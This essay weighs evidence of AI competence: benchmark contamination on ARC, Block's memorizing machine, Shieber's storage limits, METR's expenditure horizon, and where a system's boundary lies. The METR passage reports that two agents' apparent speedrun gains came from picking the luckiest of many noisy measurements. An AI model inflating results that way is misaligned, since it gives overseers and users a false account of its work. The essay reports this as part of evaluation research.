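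A model's practice is harder to count than its moves. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on puzzles written as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice shows less intelligence than the same score without it.

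Some critics think the definition is too closely tied to one kind of test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for a class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts comparisons with human efficiency as useful evidence, but not as the standard for good reasoning.

### Block's machine

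The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation two people could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line. It could reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

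He also gave a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with all the moves.

Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if its designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. Deep Blue's designers wrote its evaluation function, but nobody had thought of its moves beforehand, so it was at least not in Jones's position. It is harder to say whether it had the "richness" of processing that Block thinks intelligence requires, since he admits he can't define the term.

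Block argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He roughly estimated that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but in reply to the objection that no such machine could exist, he added that the laws of physics might allow it. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he conceded that the machine was impossible but said his point was conceptual.

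The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, used the storage problem to defend tests of behaviour. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of conversations the machine must store. If the universe can hold S bits, the longest conversation that stored replies can cover is therefore about

log₂ S bits

Shieber took an estimate that the universe can store 10^120 bits and raised it to 10^200 to be safe, which would let a memorizing machine handle about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also allowed for the time a signal needs to cross such a huge machine, which lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile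 and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

Asking many fresh questions also guards against luck. Shieber calculated that a machine able to handle at most half of all possible conversations has about a one in 10^27 chance of handling over three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones.

Block is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, and Shieber is right that a good enough test can rule out stored replies in practice. But Shieber's argument works only if nobody can predict the questions. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a program could easily store an answer to each. The questions must also cover all the situations that matter, and thousands of ordinary Go games would hardly ever include the ring positions that KataGo misjudges.

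A stored table can even beat a better method on a benchmark. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and gets 83% of the test right. The other uses Newton's formula without accounting for air resistance and gets 76%, but only it can give an answer for a time that nobody has recorded.

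### What the same result would cost from people

If only the result and its cost matter, the natural comparison is with what people would achieve for the same money. METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the largest equal spending at which an agent still matches a person. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human score, the horizon is the largest x for which

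s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR also defines the most that an agent could save its user. It subtracts each amount spent on the agent from what people would charge for the same score, and takes the largest difference.

For example, suppose that people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500, while an agent speeds it up by √x% for x thousand dollars. Both reach 2.5% at $6,250, so that is the expenditure horizon. But the user should stop paying the agent at about $1,560. By then the agent has achieved a 1.25% speedup, which would have cost $3,125 in labour, and each further dollar produces a larger speedup if it is spent on people.

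METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR measured their final programs again, because they had been picking the luckiest of many noisy measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that these horizons are tiny compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort on the project, and that METR had not tested newer models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

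Running an agent twice doesn't necessarily double the gain, even if the agent beats people on a $1,000 budget. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. Similarly, a model may solve half of a benchmark's tasks and gain nothing from more tries at the rest.

The expenditure horizon works best when progress is fairly steady. It works poorly for open mathematical problems, where there may be no measurable progress until the proof is finished. If agents do better than people at every budget, there is also no horizon to report, though one can still compare the costs of reaching the same score.

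### The seven cases side by side

The table puts five questions to each case.

| Case | Who recognises success? | Does it recur on a rerun? | Does it beat guessing or plain enumeration? | Does it carry over to altered tasks? | What does it cost beside a human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games (Deep Blue, KataGo) | The rules, when the game ends | KataGo wins consistently in ordinary play | Yes, nobody can list every line of play | KataGo fails on ring positions | Special hardware in 1997, a personal computer by 2006 |
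| Programming contests (AlphaCode) | Example tests, then the contest's judge | Average rank near the median over ten contests | Yes, random programs would fail | Yes, to new contest problems | Up to a million programs per problem, where people write a few drafts |
| Base models with hundreds of tries | An answer key or hidden tests | Rarely on the hardest problems | Yes on programs, less clearly on short numerical answers | Little evidence | Cheap tries, but somebody must already have the answers |
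| Selection among many answers | A vote, a scoring model or the model itself | Usually, since large votes settle down, sometimes on a wrong answer | Yes, if the selection is good enough | A verifier's error rate changes from model to model | Many samples per answer, and 800,000 human labels for one scorer |
| ARC puzzles (o3 preview) | Probably a vote | No published reruns, but six samples already gave 75.7% | Yes, though search without AI can solve about half | Poorly, since the released o3 got about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | About $4,560 a puzzle, against $5 |
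| Open mathematical problems | Lean or mathematicians | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 6 of 6 attempts at one conjecture and 0 of 172 at 56 others | Yes for the unit-distance proof, but the rank records relied heavily on enumeration | Astra resolved 5 of 68 conjectures | About $44,000 per conjecture that people had failed to resolve |
| Cyber-attack tests ("The Last Ones") | The network's responses, then the test software | 3 runs in 10 for the first model to finish | Yes, 32 blind steps would be hopeless | Newer models finished a harder network, but "The Last Ones" has no defenders | About $85 for a long run, against 20 hours of an expert's time |

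In every case, extra computation improved results only as far as some method could separate good attempts from bad ones. The evidence is weakest on altered tasks, and several of the results there are poor. The cost column is the least stable, since costs can change greatly within a year while the model stays the same.

### Cases on which the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most on the o3 preview's ARC score. The model solved 87.5% of a hidden puzzle set, so it did well by the standard of reliable success. But it cost about 900 times as much as a person, which is very poor value by METR's measures. Under Chollet's definition, its training on public ARC puzzles also counts against it, although he called the result a breakthrough.

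Block's question of how a system produces its answers applies to the grid puzzles, because the released o3 often got a grid right using a rule the designers had not intended. Harding and Sharadin's test could expose such a rule. The evaluator would alter the puzzle so that the intended and unintended rules gave different grids, then see which grid the model produced. Experiments could therefore settle much of this disagreement.

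Cost is different, because no experiment on the model can settle a disagreement between someone who cares only about price and someone who cares about reliability. If a low price were part of competence, a price cut could have made the preview competent without changing what it did. It makes more sense to say that the preview could already solve most of the puzzles, but that solving them that way wasn't worth the money.

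How much KataGo's weakness matters depends on who chooses the situations it faces. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from one that holds only where a system is in use. Someone who has memorised every vase an auctioneer handles can spot forgeries there without being able to recognise them in general. KataGo's strength is partly of this second kind. It is an excellent sparring partner for a player who wants normal games, and for that purpose the ring attack hardly matters. A similar weakness would matter a great deal in a security program, because an opponent will look for whatever the program gets wrong.

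The accounts disagree less about the unit-distance proof than one might expect. The proof probably cost a few hundred dollars, not counting failed attempts. Nobody had found one in 80 years, so the model could not have looked it up. Testing a model on an open problem is thus a good safeguard against stored answers, provided that the problem really is open, unlike the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved" in 2025. Success on reruns of one problem is evidence that the model can prove that theorem, but a claim that it can solve open problems in general requires tests on many of them.

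### What the competence belongs to

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained parameters and architecture, and treat sampling and scaffolding as conditions under which it runs. This causes a problem if taken literally, because their definition requires only that the model reliably succeed under some conditions, which might include thousands of tries and an answer key.

Each AIME question has 1,000 possible answers. If a program guesses at random 5,000 times per question and an answer key picks out the right guess, the combined system answers 99.3% of questions correctly. It even passes the test for trying, because its output changes when the correct answer changes but not when the question is only reworded. The word "solved" applies to the whole system but not to the guesser, which, like Jones, is passing on someone else's work, since all the mathematics is in the key.

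Harding and Sharadin offer a partial answer. They suggest treating anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and adding a complicated scaffold as creating a new model. They also regard the model's boundary as largely a matter of convention. That seems right, so anyone who claims competence has to say where they draw the boundary.

Researchers can find out how much each part of a system contributes by replacing it. In the AIME example, replacing the guesser with a brilliant mathematician would barely raise the score, so the score is almost no evidence of the guesser's ability. By contrast, when DeepMind kept AlphaCode's four steps but used better models, the system solved far more problems with the same number of samples. OpenAI's Codex-S scored much higher when OpenAI used each problem's own tests to choose among the samples than when it used the model's probabilities.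 The higher score measures Codex-S together with the tests, so anyone using the model without them should expect a much lower score.

Sometimes the system includes people. Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish a trained model, a model with tools or other resources, and a "distributed system", in which understanding need not belong to any one part. For example, a scientific community might understand something that none of its members fully understands. Competence can be distributed in the same way. The record elliptic curves came from a surface that Elkies had constructed, people who chose where to search, and software that went through enormous numbers of curves. "Claude found a curve of rank 31" is a fair short description, but it leaves out most of the system that found the curve.

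People also choose which results to publish. When a company announces only the proofs that worked, the company, its model and whoever checked the proofs have together solved those problems, but the model may fail on nearly every problem a customer gives it.

Users can gain abilities that a model lacks. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone. For safety, what users can do with a model often matters more than what it can do by itself, and testing only the model can miss these abilities. METR notes that a person and an agent may do better together than either would alone, but also cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI than without it.

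The boundary can also move as models improve. AlphaCode relied on separate software to test its programs, but OpenAI's o3 learned to do part of that checking itself.
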